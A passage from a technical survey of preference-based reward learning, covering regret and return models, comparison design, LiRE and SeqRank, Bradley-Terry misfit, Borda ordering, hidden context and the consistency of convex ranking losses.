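To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards as dollar amounts, then had them compare short segments of a delivery van's route on a 10 × 10 grid. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained. The average loss on held-out labels was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the return model, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss. These losses roughly correspond to assigning the actual choice a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well.

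Pairs with the same difference in return provide more direct evidence. Among these, participants tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 in both groups tested. The return model cannot explain this pattern, but the data come from one simple task in which actions had deterministic outcomes.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when labels follow regret but training assumes they follow return. The regret and return models both apply the logistic function to a difference between two sums, so training fits whichever per-step quantity produced the labels. With regret labels, that quantity is the optimal advantage, which sums to minus the regret over a segment. It is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse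 one.

This mistake can leave the order of complete trajectories intact. With error-free learning, the robot's trajectories A, B and C have learned returns of 0, −2 and −3 instead of 3, 1 and 0. All three returns drop by V*(start), so their ranking doesn't change. But V*(start) differs between starting points. If the robot starts next to the table and goes straight there, its true return is 4, which is higher than A's 3. Both trajectories have zero regret, so both have a learned return of 0.

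Knox and colleagues prove that the exact optimal advantage, used as a reward, has the same optimal policies as the true reward. A learned approximation may have different ones if its highest value in some state is not 0. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot rule this out, because adding a constant to every step does not change the predicted preferences. In the task where each step costs 1 point, stepping away from the goal and back has a total advantage of −2. If the learned values are more than 1 point too high at every step, this loop has a positive total, and the agent gains by repeating it forever. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned value in each state, which avoids the problem because adding a constant does not change which action is highest.

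### The case for the return model

The return model is often adequate even if people judge by regret, because when outcomes are deterministic, the two models predict the same preferences between complete trajectories that start in the same state. This covers the common case in which raters compare two answers to one prompt, if the answer ends the interaction.

The return model also assumes less about raters and is easier to train with. The regret model assumes that people can recognize the best available behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't know well. Training with it also requires an estimate of V*, which changes whenever the learned reward changes, so Knox and colleagues had to approximate it. In their delivery task, both models led to near-optimal policies with about 180 or more human labels, and the regret model did so more often with about 90 or fewer. However, Knox and colleagues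 had added a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the return model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

Assuming that people judge by regret can also go wrong when they actually judge by return. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) constructs an environment in which this mistake produces a misaligned reward. In the car example, a rater who counts only the rewards inside the clip may prefer the car heading for the wall to the one that escapes with a scrape. A learner that assumes regret would take this preference as evidence that driving at the wall is the better decision.

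The same paper considers a compromise in which people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards plus their estimate of the final state's value. Setting that estimate to 0 gives the return model, so a learner that assumes this compromise can still recover the preferences of people who judge by return alone.

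## Which comparisons fix the whole order

Even when some reward in the class can express the true order, the labels still have to determine that order. Raters seldom compare every pair, since a hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs. Many of these comparisons are redundant, because if A beats B and B beats C, it follows that A ranks above C.

### Neighbours in the ranking

Error-free comparisons alone fix a strict order of M trajectories exactly when they include all M − 1 pairs of neighbours, meaning trajectories next to each other in the true order. If nobody has compared the trajectories ranked 41st and 42nd, for example, the labels fit either order of the two, because every other trajectory is above both or below both. If raters have compared every neighbouring pair, their answers form a single chain from best to worst.

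A ranking of 100 trajectories has only 99 neighbouring pairs, but nobody can identify them without knowing the ranking. To guarantee that it covers them, a plan that sets all the comparisons in advance has to include all 4,950 pairs, since any two trajectories could turn out to be neighbours. If a plan includes each pair independently with probability 0.9, the probability that it covers all the neighbouring pairs is 0.9^99, or about 3 in 100,000. To raise that to 50%, it would have to include each pair with probability 0.993.

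Missing the comparisons between a few neighbouring trajectories barely lowers the usual scores. If each pair is compared with probability 0.9, only about 12 of the 4,950 pairs stay undecided on average. Even if the trained model ordered all 12 wrongly, Kendall's tau would be 0.995.

A method needs far fewer comparisons if it chooses each one based on earlier answers, as a sorting algorithm does. A hundred trajectories have 100! possible orders, and in the worst case an answer rules out no more than half of those that remain. Any method therefore needs at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, which is log₂(100!) rounded up. Binary insertion comes close, with at most 573. It compares each new trajectory with the middle of the list sorted so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds the right place.

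### How a reward class fills the gaps

These counts assume that a comparison provides information about other trajectories only by chaining. It provides more when the reward class is restricted. Suppose the reward for the robot with the cup has only two unknowns, a penalty p for each step and a penalty q for a spill. Raters prefer A (two steps) to both B (four steps) and C (two steps and a spill), which shows only that p and q are positive. B beats C if q is more than 2p, which these preferences don't determine. If raters also prefer a clean five-step trip to a three-step trip with a spill, then B beats C, because both comparisons weigh two extra steps against a spill.

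In general, error-free labels determine how a linear reward orders an uncompared pair exactly when that pair's difference vector is a positively weighted sum of difference vectors from compared pairs. This can save many comparisons. With two features per trajectory, only the direction of the two weights matters, and a hundred trajectories have at most 9,900 possible orders. One comparison leaves at most 4,950 of them, and 13 more, each chosen to halve the remaining orders, leave one, so 14 comparisons can replace 525.

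If the reward class leaves out something that matters, it can misorder trajectories that raters didn't compare. For example, a reward that counts only steps would rank the spill C above the detour B. If raters had compared only trajectories without spills, this reward could fit every label, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake.

The problem with a flexible class is instead that many of its rewards fit the labels but order the remaining pairs differently. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that is easy to inspect, because the reward is a decision tree. The tree uses simple rules to sort each moment of a trajectory into a category, and each category has a fixed reward. In one task, an aircraft has to follow another at a distance of 20 units without flying too low. A programmed reward supplied labels for 1,000 pairs drawn from 200 trajectories,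 about 5% of the possible pairs.

The best tree had 17 categories and learned the altitude limit correctly. But it had no rule for distances below 43.3, so it never learned the target of 20, perhaps because too few comparisons depended on it. It also used features that aren't part of the true reward, such as whether the aircraft were getting closer. One category contained a single moment, when the aircraft was very far from its target, which the tree rated too highly because it came from the eighth-best trajectory. An agent trained on this tree still did slightly better than one trained on the true reward, so these mistakes did no visible harm in this task.

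### A gap that equal-length segments cannot close

Some gaps stay open no matter how many comparisons raters make. Comparisons between equally long segments cannot detect a constant bonus per step, even though such a bonus can change the order of complete runs:

| Run | Original return | Return with 0.1 more per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 10 | 20 |
| 200 steps | 5 | 25 |

Any bonus above 0.05 per step reverses the order of these two runs. Even a million labelled pairs of 25-step segments would fit both orders equally well, but comparisons between segments of different lengths could help distinguish them.

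Designers can set the sign of the rewards by hand. In a landing task where episodes can end early, Bewley and colleagues required all rewards to be negative so that the agent would not gain by staying in the air. They chose this sign because they knew an early end usually meant success, which the labels alone might not have shown.

### Margin and connectivity

Noisy comparisons can provide information that error-free ones don't, because under the Bradley-Terry model, repeated comparisons of two trajectories show how far apart their scores are as well as which is higher. Pukdee and colleagues study how well training recovers the order from a finite number of these noisy labels, and identify two properties of the data that affect the result.

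The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two trajectories. If the error in the learned score difference is smaller than the margin, the learned reward orders the pair correctly. An error equal to the margin can produce a tie.

The second is connectivity, written λ, which measures whether the compared pairs can distinguish between the rewards in the class. For two rewards f and g, consider the ratio of two quantities. The numerator is the average, over the compared pairs, of their squared disagreement about the difference in score. The denominator is the variance of f − g over the items to be ranked. λ is the lowest value of this ratio for any f and g in the class. It is zero if two rewards agree about the difference in score on every compared pair but disagree elsewhere. This can happen when the labels cover only segments of equal length, the class allows a constant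 bonus per step, and the runs to be ranked differ in length.

If every trajectory has its own adjustable score, λ depends only on how often raters compare each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that it equals the number of trajectories times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian, a matrix that describes the network of comparisons. For a hundred trajectories, this formula gives:

| Pairs compared, all equally often | Number of pairs | Connectivity | What error-free labels fix |
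|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 2.02 | The whole order |
| One trajectory with each of the others | 99 | 1.01 | Which trajectories are above it and which below |
| Neighbours only | 99 | 0.001 | The whole order |

A chain of neighbours, the best small design for error-free labels, is therefore the worst of the three by connectivity. Errors in its estimated gaps add up from one end to the other. When all comparisons involve one central trajectory, noisy labels show how often each of the others beats it, and these rates rank them all. Without noise, every trajectory above the central one wins every time, so the labels can't rank those trajectories against each other.

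The two properties come together in a bound on pairwise accuracy. If the class contains the true score and all its scores are bounded, then with high probability

accuracy ≥ (share of pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × C / (k² λ)

for any positive k. Here D is a constant, and C grows with the flexibility of the class and shrinks as labels accumulate. The subtracted term limits the share of pairs whose learned difference is wrong by k or more. Halving the connectivity doubles this term.

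The bound is too loose to certify a whole order in practice. A hundred trajectories form 4,950 pairs, so the subtracted term would have to fall below about 1/4,950 with k equal to the smallest margin. Since C typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, raising the guarantee from 90% of pairs to all of them would take about 245,000 times as many labels. A chain of neighbours may also do better than its connectivity suggests, because distant trajectories have larger margins.

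Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items with true scores between −1 and 1. In one experiment they kept the order but spaced the scores evenly, 0.125 apart. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few labels, especially on the pairs that had been closest together, but helped less as labels were added. The labels were still very noisy, because under the Bradley-Terry model the better of two neighbouring items wins only 53% of the time at this spacing.

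Another experiment varied the losing items from "easy negatives" with low scores to "hard negatives" with high ones. Both extremes gave low connectivity and poor accuracy. The experiment also changed the winners, to keep the true scores the same. With very easy negatives, winners and losers both came mostly from the bottom of the ranking, and with very hard negatives both came from the top. The result therefore shows that accuracy suffers when comparisons cover only one end of the ranking, but it doesn't show that pairing a good answer with an obviously bad one is harmful.

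When Pukdee and colleagues chose the losing items to maximize connectivity, accuracy improved only if the margins were already large. Their selection method also requires the true scores, which are unknown in practice.

### Building a ranked list from pairwise answers

Methods that chain answers together try to get more labelled pairs from each comparison. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the number of labelled pairs per comparison the feedback efficiency. It is 1 when raters compare separate, randomly chosen pairs. The sequential version of their method, SeqRank, compares each new trajectory with the previous one and yields 1.392 pairs per comparison on average in long sequences. The root version compares each new trajectory with the best one so far and yields 2.

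For 100 trajectories, 99 comparisons give about 137 pairs with the sequential version and 190 with the root version, so the order of most of the 4,950 possible pairs remains unknown. The extra pairs still helped, and the root version improved average reward in simulated locomotion by 29.0% and success rates in simulated manipulation by 25.0% compared with separate pairs.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) instead builds a full ranking by binary insertion, in a method called LiRE. A rater compares each new segment with one already in the list and calls it better, worse or equal. If they are equal, the new segment joins the other's group. Otherwise the search continues in the better or worse half of the list. LiRE then labels every pair by the two segments' positions in the list and trains a reward model on these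 pairs, usually with a pairwise loss.

Without ties, a list of a hundred segments yields at least 8.6 pairs per comparison. In the experiments, where ties were common, LiRE averaged 11.3, against 2.2 for the sequential version of SeqRank. Choi and colleagues did not test SeqRank's root version. LiRE's segments are less varied, though, since it used only 0.47 new ones per comparison, while separate pairs use two.

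By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 comparisons, so a budget of 500 comparisons produces five lists of about 47 segments each. Segments in different lists are never compared, so the lists give preferences for only about a fifth of all segment pairs. The reward model has to generalize to rank segments from different lists.

The main tests used eight tasks with a simulated robot arm. Agents learned through offline reinforcement learning, which uses stored data without further practice. In some popular offline datasets, agents do well even with a meaningless reward, so Choi and colleagues collected new data where the reward matters. On the box-closing task, for example, agents succeeded 93% of the time with the true reward and 0.5% of the time with a reward of zero everywhere. The simulated labels followed the true reward.

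With 500 comparisons, success rates averaged 75% for LiRE and 40% for the standard method with separate pairs. The difference was largest when the robot had to press a button behind a wall, where LiRE succeeded 79% of the time and the standard method 0.1%. LiRE did slightly worse than the standard method on a sweeping task, at 78% compared with 80%. With 1,000 comparisons, LiRE's average rose to 83%.

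On a second dataset, LiRE reached 50% on a hammering task, where no other method exceeded 8%. But it reached 25% on a box-closing task, where a method that trains the policy directly from preferences reached 41%.

One author also gave 200 real answers for each method on a button-pressing task. LiRE succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 38% for the standard method. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and one task.

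### The list and the score function

Besides choosing comparisons differently, LiRE drops the exponentials from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the predicted chance of preferring A to B is G(A) / (G(A) + G(B)), with all rewards kept positive. Returns of 2 and 1 then predict the same preference as returns of 20 and 10. This doesn't necessarily change the order of the segments, but it widens the differences between the best ones, which can help an agent choose among them.

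Choi and colleagues report results for the list and the linear formula separately. Averaged over the eight tasks, with 500 comparisons, the success rates are:

| Passes through the data | Separate pairs, exponential | List, exponential | Separate pairs, linear | List, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 40% | 46% | 54% | 75% |
| 5,000 | 57% | 75% | not reported | 81% |

After 300 passes, the list alone adds about 5 percentage points and the linear formula alone adds 13. Together they add 34, so most of the headline gain depends on combining them. After 5,000 passes, the list alone adds 18 points, and the linear formula adds 6 more, mostly from the task with the wall. The result for that task may be a copying error, because it matches another task's result exactly, including the standard deviation.

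Some of the advantage of LiRE's list after an equal number of passes may come from extra training. If one pass covers every labelled pair, LiRE makes about 11 times as many updates per pass as training on separate pairs. With the exponential formula, separate pairs reached 57% after 5,000 passes, while the list reached 46% after 300.

Better evidence for the list comes from changing its length while keeping the linear formula and the total of 500 comparisons:

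| Comparisons per list | Pressing a button | Pulling a lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (separate pairs) | 37% | 70% |
| 10 | 54% | 70% |
| 100 | 67% | 96% |
| 500 (a single list) | 78% | 99% |

The single list, which puts all its segments in one order, did best on both tasks. The test with real answers gave a similar result. With the exponential formula, the list raised success from 38% to 78%.

Choi and colleagues also trained on the lists with a listwise loss, a simplification of the Plackett-Luce loss. This loss samples ten segments at a time and compares the predicted chance that each is the best with a target based on its rank. With 500 comparisons, its average success rate was 67%, against 75% for the pairwise loss, which did better on five of the eight tasks. Nearly all of the difference comes from the task with the wall, and without it both losses average 74%. With 1,000 comparisons, the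 pairwise loss did better on six tasks and averaged 83% against 70%. That lead doesn't depend on the task with the wall, but the experiment tested only one listwise loss.

### Whether a list reveals the strength of preferences

Choi and colleagues attribute LiRE's success to information about preference strength. They argue that a list ranking c above b and b above a shows that c is preferred more strongly over a than over b. This is true, but it follows from the order alone, since the gap between c and a contains the gap between c and b. The list doesn't show whether b is closer to a or to c. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 10 for a, b and c produce the same list as scores of 0, 9 and 10.

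Training on every pair in the list cannot recover the missing information. Suppose each of the three segments has its own score between 0 and 1. The logistic loss is lowest at scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 whatever the true values are, so the equal spacing comes from the loss.

The simulated labels contained some information about preference strength. They treated two segments as equal if their true returns differed by less than 12.5, so any strict preference meant a difference of at least 12.5. LiRE performed worse when this threshold was higher, which Choi and colleagues take as support for their explanation. But a higher threshold also hides more of the order, which could explain the drop too.

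The threshold also breaks LiRE's assumption that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. With returns of 0, 10 and 20, each neighboring pair counts as equal, but 0 and 20 do not. As a result, correct answers can produce a wrong list. Suppose a list starts with a segment whose return is 20. Segments with returns of 10 and 30 both count as equal to it, so they join its group. The rater then compares a new segment, with a return of 12, to the one with a return of 30 and calls it worse. LiRE places the new segment below the whole group, including the segment with a return of 10, even though 12 is higher.

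A simpler explanation for the gains is that lists connect the comparisons. Five hundred separate pairs usually involve a thousand different segments, so no chain of comparisons links one pair to another. A list links all its segments, so the labels rule out many more reward functions.

Connecting the answers also means that one mistake can make many labels wrong. If a rater wrongly calls the best segment worse than the middle one, binary insertion places the best segment near the middle of the list, and about half of the labels involving it are wrong. LiRE still tolerated simulated noise better than separate pairs. On the lever task, using the linear formula for both, LiRE did better with 30% of the answers flipped than separate pairs did with none flipped. Raters also cannot work on one list in parallel, because each comparison depends on the answers before it.

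### Later results on rankings and the choice of pairs

Theory now supports part of the case for longer rankings. Earlier guarantees for learning from rankings did not improve with the length of the ranking and could get worse, but Lee, Yi and Oh prove one that improves in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2025). They also show that no method can do much better, by proving a lower bound on the error proportional to d/(K√T), where d is the number of features, K is the largest number of items in a ranking and T is the number of rounds.

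If the error follows this formula, ranking eight items instead of two divides it by four. Collecting 16 times as many separate pairs would do the same, and sorting eight items takes up to 16 comparisons, so the two approaches need about the same number of comparisons at that length. Longer rankings need fewer comparisons than separate pairs to reach the same error, because K² grows faster than the number of comparisons needed to sort K items. This estimate ignores constant factors, and a rater who can rank eight items at a glance would need less effort.

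Another approach keeps separate comparisons but chooses them one at a time. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, estimate a range of plausible scores for each item and use it to pick the next pair. In their simulations, choosing pairs by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is, worked best at low to moderate noise. At the highest noise levels, rankings were better when the rule chose the comparison expected to spread the estimated scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty. This is likely because the most uncertain pairs often have similar scores, and when noise is high, an answer about such a pair is little better than chance.

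## How noisy labels can reverse the order

Random mistakes by raters do not necessarily change the order. If raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the win rate for each compared pair determines the difference in their returns, and these differences add up along a chain of comparisons. So if every pair of trajectories is linked by some chain, unlimited labels determine all the differences in return, and therefore the order.

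With a limited number of labels, the best fit may not be finite, just as with error-free labels. Fang and colleagues report Ford's 1957 finding that the fit is finite and unique exactly when, for every split of the trajectories into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

Labels can also fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly when the underlying score is not the one the developer intended. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the winner and loser of each pair are drawn independently from two separate sources for the same prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the winners' source's rate of producing it and the losers' source's rate. Suppose a developer takes every preferred answer from a strong language model and every rejected one from a weak model. A neatly formatted answer that the strong model gives 20% of the time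 and the weak one 2% gets a score of log 10, or 2.3. A plain answer with rates of 30% and 10% gets log 3, or 1.1. Training recovers these scores and ranks the formatted answer above the plain one, whether or not it is better.

### The closest Bradley-Terry model

When the labels don't follow the model, training still returns scores. Pukdee and colleagues show what these scores are. Let p be the rate at which raters prefer one trajectory to another, and q the rate that the model predicts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence,

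p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. With unlimited labels, the logistic loss is a constant plus the sum of these divergences, each weighted by how often raters compare the pair. Training therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the observed rates. The closest model can have a different order.

For example, raters might prefer trajectory a to b 51% of the time, a to c 51% of the time, and b to c 99% of the time. The majority order is then a, b, c, with no cycle. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the scores that minimize the pairwise logistic loss are 0 for a, 0.69 for b and −0.78 for c, so b ranks first.

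| Preference | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 51% | 33% |
| a over c | 51% | 69% |
| b over c | 99% | 81% |

More labels don't help, because these are already the rates for an unlimited number of labels. The three divergences add up to 0.30 for the fitted scores, and to at least 0.38 for any scores that place *a* equal to or above *b*.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these labels because a is nearly even with both b and c, although b beats c 99% of the time. Under the model, a trajectory at least as good as b must beat c at least as often as b does. Fang and colleagues call this property strong stochastic transitivity. It holds for every model in which the chance of winning rises with the difference between two scores, so replacing the logistic function with another such curve would not make the model fit.

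### Why the fit follows the Borda order

At the minimum of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. If s_i is the score of trajectory i, σ is the logistic function and p_ij is the rate at which i beats j, the derivative of the loss on that pair with respect to s_i is σ(s_i − s_j) − p_ij. With equally frequent comparisons, these derivatives must add up to zero for every trajectory:

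Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j p_ij.

The left side is the sum of i's predicted win rates, and the right side is the sum of its observed ones. In the table, a's observed rates sum to 0.51 + 0.51 = 1.02, and its fitted rates sum to 0.33 + 0.69 = 1.02. Each trajectory's total matches in this way, even though the fitted rate differs from the observed rate for every pair.

A trajectory with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, and so a higher predicted total of wins. Since predicted and observed totals are equal, sorting by score is the same as sorting by average win rate, which gives the Borda order. The averages here are 74% for b, 51% for a and 25% for c. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this equivalence in general, including for a loss with a penalty on squared scores. Their theorem assumes that every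 item can have its own score. With a linear reward, minimizing the loss equates predicted and observed totals of features instead of wins, so the learned order need not be the Borda order.

A trajectory's average win rate depends on its opponents. Without c in the data, a would rank first because it beats b 51% of the time. Adding c puts b ahead of a, even though raters' preferences between a and b haven't changed.

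The Borda order and the majority order agree whenever the observed rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because the better of two trajectories then does at least as well against every third one. This makes the logistic loss more robust than the example suggests. Suppose raters make a mistake 10% of the time on every pair, however large the difference. This contradicts the Bradley-Terry model, in which obvious pairs produce fewer mistakes. The loss still gives the right order if every pair is compared equally often.

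### When raters compare some pairs more often

Even with this simple kind of noise, the order can reverse if raters don't compare all pairs equally often. Number four trajectories from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and suppose again that the better one wins 90% of the time. Raters compare only 1 with 2, 1 with 4, and 3 with 4. The model turns each 90% win rate into a score gap of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. It scores trajectories 2 and 4 lower than trajectory 1 by 2.2, and trajectory 3 higher than trajectory 4 by 2.2. Trajectory 3 therefore ties with trajectory 1 and scores 2.2 above trajectory 2, which is truly better than 3.

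Error-free labels on these three pairs would leave the order of 2 and 3 undetermined. The noisy labels appear to determine it only because the model treats the error rate as a measure of distance. Direct comparisons of 2 with 3 correct the order once they are about 16% as frequent as comparisons of each of the other pairs.

In the example with rates of 51%, 51% and 99%, the choice of pairs can produce several orders:

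| Pairs compared | Order of the fitted scores |
|---|---|
| All three, equally often | b, a, c |
| a with b, and b with c | a, b, c |
| a with c, and b with c | b, a, c |
| a with b, and a with c | a, then b and c tied |
| All three, a with b over 24 times as often as each other pair | a, b, c |

Leaving out a comparison can restore the majority order, because two pairs that form a chain never conflict and the model fits both rates exactly.

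### Which order is the true one

Whether the fit is wrong depends on where the noise comes from. If there is one true return and raters are right more often than not on every pair, the majority order is the true order. The rates in the example could plausibly arise this way. Answers b and c might be identical except for one obvious mistake in c, while a takes such a different approach that comparing it with either is close to guesswork. A loss that follows average win rates then puts a and b in the wrong order.

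Noise can easily reverse the majority order, however. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the majority order disagrees with 99 of the 300 labels and the Borda order disagrees with 101. Losses that count misordered pairs, such as Soft-TAC, are designed to minimize this number of disagreements. Raters would need to compare a with b about 6,800 times for the better one to have a 95% chance of winning the observed majority. If raters are also biased on a few pairs, the majority on those pairs is wrong however many labels they give. This bias affects the Borda order less when there are many trajectories, because each pair is only one term in an average.

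There may also be no single true return. The same rates arise if 50% of raters rank the answers a, b, c, 1% rank them a, c, b, and 49% rank them b, c, a. None of them is mistaken, but they are divided over a, which 51% put first and 49% put last. Both rules are long established in voting theory, and here they disagree. The majority rule picks a, which would win a vote against either rival, and the Borda rule picks b, which only 1% rank last.

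### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, information that only the rater had, and lapses of judgement.

In the paper's main illustration, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score this information low, even though missing it harms the minority far more than reading it inconveniences the majority.

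Ranking answers by their average value across raters would favour mentioning the grants. But that average depends on how strongly each rater prefers an answer, and comparisons show only which answer they prefer. The next table gives two sets of values that would produce the same labels from the divided raters above. Each cell lists the values for the groups of 50%, 1% and 49%.

| Answer | Values, case one | Average | Values, case two | Average |
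|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10, 10, 0 | 5.10 | 2, 2, 0 | 1.02 |
| b | 2, 0, 2 | 1.98 | 1, 0, 10 | 5.40 |
| c | 0, 2, 1 | 0.51 | 0, 1, 9 | 4.42 |

The order by average value is a, b, c in case one and b, c, a in case two, but the logistic loss gives b, a, c in both. In case one, it ranks b above a even though a majority favours the more valuable answer on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels, because different values can produce the same data.

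The fitted order does match the order by average value, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every answer. Normally distributed noise meets those conditions. The result doesn't cover noise that is much larger for some answers than for others.

One simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the effect of unequal noise can be. Options lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and an option at x < 0.8 is always worth x. A single hidden coin toss makes all the options from 0.8 upwards worth either 2x or 0, so the average value of each is still x. An option at 0.9 has a Borda count of 0.5, the same as a safe option at 0.4. The scores of a model trained on comparisons between these options closely followed the Borda count.

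Siththaranjan and colleagues explain this by noting that an option's Borda count equals its percentile among all the options, averaged over the hidden contexts. Percentiles ignore the intensity of preferences, so a student who urgently needs the grant information and one who slightly prefers it can give it the same percentile. Ignoring intensity can do harm, as in the chatbot example, but they note that it also keeps a few people with extreme preferences from dominating.

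The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to misreport. In the divided population, the 50% who rank the answers a, b, c can move a into first place by claiming to prefer c to b. The average win rate of b then falls from 74% to 49%, while c rises to 50% and a stays at 51%.

#### Detecting and separating the contexts

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of one score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The combined data do not indicate which criterion applied to each pair. The answers explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels, and only 53% for both together.

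The mixture also affected how reward models scored jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts. The rate was 3.7% with harmlessness labels and 25.1% with both. One version of the new model did worse, at 32.1%, when it ranked answers by their average value. Ranking by a very pessimistic estimate, the lowest 1% of the predicted range, lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. So the gain came from caution about disputed answers, which suits a safety filter but doesn't recover the order under either criterion.

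A more ambitious approach fits several Bradley-Terry models at once, one for each hidden group. Fang and colleagues, surveying this work in 2026, report that comparisons can determine two groups in almost all cases if there are at least five items and raters compare every pair. In the remaining cases, different groups produce identical rates. Complete rankings of three items cannot separate even two groups when each group follows its own Plackett-Luce model. Where the groups can be separated, someone still has to decide how much weight each gets in a single reward.

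### What convex losses can guarantee

Statisticians have asked more generally which losses lead to the best ranking under noise. They first choose a target, such as the expected number of labels that a ranking contradicts. A count like this is impractical to minimize directly because it changes in jumps, so training uses a smoother surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent for the target if minimizing it gives a ranking that is best by the target, whatever the distribution of labels.

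Most surrogates are convex, meaning that the loss at a point between two sets of scores is never above the straight line joining their losses. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, which makes the function easy to minimize. For a single yes-or-no decision, many convex losses, including the logistic loss, are consistent. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan prove in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010) that summing such losses over pairs does not guarantee consistency.

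The failure occurs even with data that look easy. Consider 1,000 labels on trajectories x, y and z, in proportions that one of their proofs uses:

| Pair | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 250 | x wins all |
| y and z | 10 | y wins all |
| x and z | 740 | x wins 500, z wins 240 |

The order x, y, z contradicts the fewest labels, but the logistic loss puts y last, with scores of 0.79 for x, 0 for z and −2.47 for y. Although y has never lost to z, z beats x about a third of the time and y never beats x. These 990 comparisons with x outweigh the 10 between y and z.

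Duchi and colleagues call such data low-noise because x's net wins over z (260) are at least the sum of x's net wins over y (250) and y's over z (10). They prove that for any convex loss on score differences, under mild conditions, some low-noise data lead to the wrong order. Requiring a larger margin for stronger preferences doesn't remove the problem. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2013) prove both results under weaker assumptions in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms*.

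A simpler, linear loss works on low-noise data. It sums the loser's score minus the winner's over all labels and adds a penalty that keeps the scores finite. With a squared penalty, the best scores are proportional to net wins, which are 510 for x, −240 for y and −270 for z, so the order is right. In the earlier example, with 100 labels per pair, the net wins are 4 for a, 96 for b and −100 for c, which again gives the Borda order. The linear loss therefore corrects the distortion from uneven comparisons but cannot restore a majority order that conflicts with win totals.

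In the 2010 paper, Duchi and colleagues compared this loss with two standard ones on film ratings from 943 people. With 160,000 training pairs, its average error on new pairs, weighted by the difference in ratings, was 0.461, against 0.474 for the logistic loss. The advantage was consistent across runs but small.

The 2013 paper proposes combining the labels before training. Averaging many judgements of the same items produces a complete table of preferences, or a relevance score for each item, and convex losses can be consistent for several targets based on such scores. The method needs enough judgements of the same items, so it helps little when each prompt has only one labelled pair. It also changes the target, because the order given by the combined scores may not be the one that contradicts the fewest labels.

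### Why the fewest contradictions are hard to find

If the majority preferences form no cycle, the order with the fewest contradictions is the majority order, and counting how many rivals each trajectory beats is enough to find it. If there are cycles, any order must overrule some majorities, and the task is to choose the ones whose overruling adds the fewest contradictions. This is the feedback arc set problem, which is NP-hard. An efficient method for every case would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Duchi and colleagues conclude that an easily minimized convex loss is almost certainly not consistent for this target.

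In 2012, Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved in *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* that no convex loss of any form is consistent for the number of contradicted preferences. Their proof removed the need for an assumption about P and NP. In their three-item counterexample, 80% of raters report only that they prefer item 3 to item 1, and 20% give the full ranking 1, 2, 3. The rankings 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are then equally good.

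Suppose the rankings 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are tied for best, and a tiny change in the labels could make either one the only best ranking. A consistent loss must then treat scores for both as optimal. For example, items 1, 2 and 3 could score 0, 2 and 1 under the first ranking and 1, 0 and 2 under the second. A convex loss cannot be higher at the average of two optimal sets of scores, so the average, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, is also optimal. But this average gives the ranking 3, 2, 1, which contradicts more preferences than either of the other two. The full proof shows that no other choice of scores avoids the conflict.

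#### Which limits apply to listwise losses

The low-noise theorems of Duchi and colleagues concern sums over pairs, so they need not apply to a listwise loss. The theorem of Calauzènes and colleagues holds however the loss uses the labels, so it covers the Plackett-Luce loss, which is convex in the scores. A neural network makes the loss non-convex in the network's parameters, but the limit still applies because the scores that minimize the loss are still wrong.

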